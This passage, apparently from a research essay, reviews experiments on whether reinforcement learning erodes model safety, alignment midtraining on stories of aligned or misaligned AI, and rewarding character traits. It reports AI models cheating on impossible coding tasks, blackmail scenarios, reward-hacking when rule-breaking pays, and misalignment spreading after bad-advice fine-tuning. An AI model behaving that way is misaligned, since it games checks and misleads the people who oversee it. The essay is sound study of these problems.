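| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, math | 9.8% → 13.8% | 81.6% → 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% → 25.0% | 81.6% → 93.2% |
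| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% → 44.1% | 81.6% → 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, math | 14.5% → 16.9% | 77.2% → 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% → 15.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, math | 26.0% → 28.6% | 64.6% → 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, math (GRPO) | 59.8% → 51.1% | 63.6% → 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, math (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% → 39.4% | – |

The average improvement after RLVR comes entirely from one math model, which answered most unsafe requests harmfully before the training. In the other four runs, including all three that started from chat models, harmful answers became slightly more common. The largest increase was in the 32-billion-parameter model. On the biggest set of requests, its share of harmful answers rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent, which is more than sampling error would easily explain.

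RLVR still did much less damage than SFT, but the comparison is not quite fair because the 32-billion-parameter model hardly improved at math under RLVR, while both SFT models improved by 10 points or more. We would expect a model that learns little from training to keep refusing as it did before. The 7-billion-parameter pretrained model is better evidence, since it gained almost 14 points in math while its harmful share rose by less than 3 points.

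Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why safety should survive. They suppose that a model first picks a line of reasoning, which has some chance g of earning the reward and some chance s of being safe. At the KL-penalized optimum, the change in the average safety rate is:

Cov(s, w) / average of w, where w = e^(g/β)

If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Suppose instead that the model uses two lines of reasoning equally often. One always succeeds and is safe 90 percent of the time, while the other always fails and is always safe. With a very weak penalty, the model ends up using only the first, and its safety rate falls from 95 to 90 percent.

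*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studies cases where independence fails. It uses tasks with verifiable rewards in which breaking the rules implied by the context earns more reward than following them. Reassuring results from ordinary math problems may not apply to such tasks.

The theory also has a fallback bound for when independence fails, but it gives no protection at the penalty strengths used, 0.0001 and 0.001. With penalties that weak and a starting model that solves half the problems, the bound allows the safety rate to change by 100 percentage points. The objective also covers only the training prompts, so it would not prevent math training from changing answers to harmful requests, which could happen through shared weights.

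The training recipe included early stopping, and Cho and colleagues tested only finished models. Their results therefore show that some RLVR runs do little harm to refusals, but they don't show what would happen in a run ten times as long.

### Documents about AI and what remains of them after reinforcement learning

If a model learns its characters during pretraining, then adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data should improve the assistant. Marks and colleagues recommend this. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that such documents made models behave better and that documents about misbehaving AI made them behave worse.

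In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the idea on a model about the size of its o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and later training. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems choose the aligned action. A second copy trained on the same number of documents in which AI systems choose the misaligned action, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

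On multiple-choice questions similar to those the documents were based on, the three models ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller than in the earlier work. On tests less like these questions, the effect mostly disappeared. The models midtrained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and each did better on one of the other two. On agentic tests, which included chances to cheat at impossible coding problems, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

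OpenAI also measured alignment during reinforcement learning. Scores on every chat test except one about blackmail improved as the number of steps grew, and more reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the choice of documents. These results are evidence against the view that long reinforcement learning wears away good behavior, at least when the rewards are hard to exploit. They also weaken the hope that developers can settle an assistant's character before reinforcement learning begins.

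The results do not refute the persona selection model, which allows later training to refine the character. The 340 million tokens may also have been too few, and the documents were all fictional scenarios of one kind. Both midtrained models did at least as well as the third model on every chat test, so training on text about AI alignment may have helped regardless of what happened in the stories.

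### Rewarding good character directly

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 percent of the data in an OpenAI reinforcement learning run with conversations in which the model earned reward for 15 character traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on the standard data alone, with the same amount of computation.

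The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users, by 9.1 percentage points on average. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined significantly on three. A model trained only on conversations about health avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the comparison model. Training on the full set of conversations but rewarding general helpfulness produced no significant gains, so the reward mattered and not just the subject matter.

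Some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more often, since refusals on the alignment tests rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent. But the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused.

The persona selection model would predict the transfer from health to coding, since a truthful doctor and an honest programmer share a trait. But the transfer does not show that the trait came from pretraining, because reinforcement learning could have built a general habit of honesty that depends little on any character in the pretraining data.

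Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the training by fine-tuning the model to give bad medical advice. They applied the same fine-tuning to a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health answers (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
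| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the bad behavior spread much less in the one that had been through reinforcement learning. The comparison can't show whether the good traits were responsible, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning. Long reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's existing character harder to change. If so, a bad character would also be harder to correct when a developer noticed it late.

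A separate test with harmful prompts compared the models more fairly, after equal amounts of reinforcement learning, and in this test the choice of reward made a difference. Telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the standard model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on good traits fell less, from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to act as a careful adviser helped both about equally.

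### Observations that would favor each side

Researchers could repeat the midtraining experiment with much longer reinforcement learning. They would train copies of a model on opposite kinds of documents, give each copy the same reinforcement learning at a fixed learning rate, and test them after, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. If the difference in behavior between the copies leveled off above zero, pretraining would still be shaping the model, but if it kept shrinking toward zero, the evidence would favor the critics.

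A second test would repeat a small fine-tuning experiment at each of those checkpoints. Researchers would choose a narrow habit, such as using the archaic bird names, and write down in advance which other traits they expected to come with it. If those traits appeared as reliably at the 10,000-step checkpoint as at the 100-step one, the model would still be drawing on characters from its pretraining data, however far its weights had moved. If the model learned only the habit, or picked up a combination of traits that no human character has, the persona selection model would be losing its value as a guide.

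Measurements of a model's internal features could provide further evidence. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1 percent of the features in a fine-tuned model were new. If that share rose steadily with reinforcement learning, and the new features determined how the model pursues goals, it would be strong evidence that something other than a pretrained character was controlling the model's behavior. New features for a tool format or a type of math problem would not be strong evidence of this. The coin-flip test is less useful here because a hidden agent and a character whose preferences leak into other text would both favor heads.

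Tasks with no human counterpart would be the hardest test. If a model's honesty in conversation still predicted its honesty while coordinating thousands of copies of itself, its character would help explain its behavior there. If that prediction began to fail as training went on, testing the assistant in conversation would reveal little about how it behaves in the work that long reinforcement learning prepares it for.
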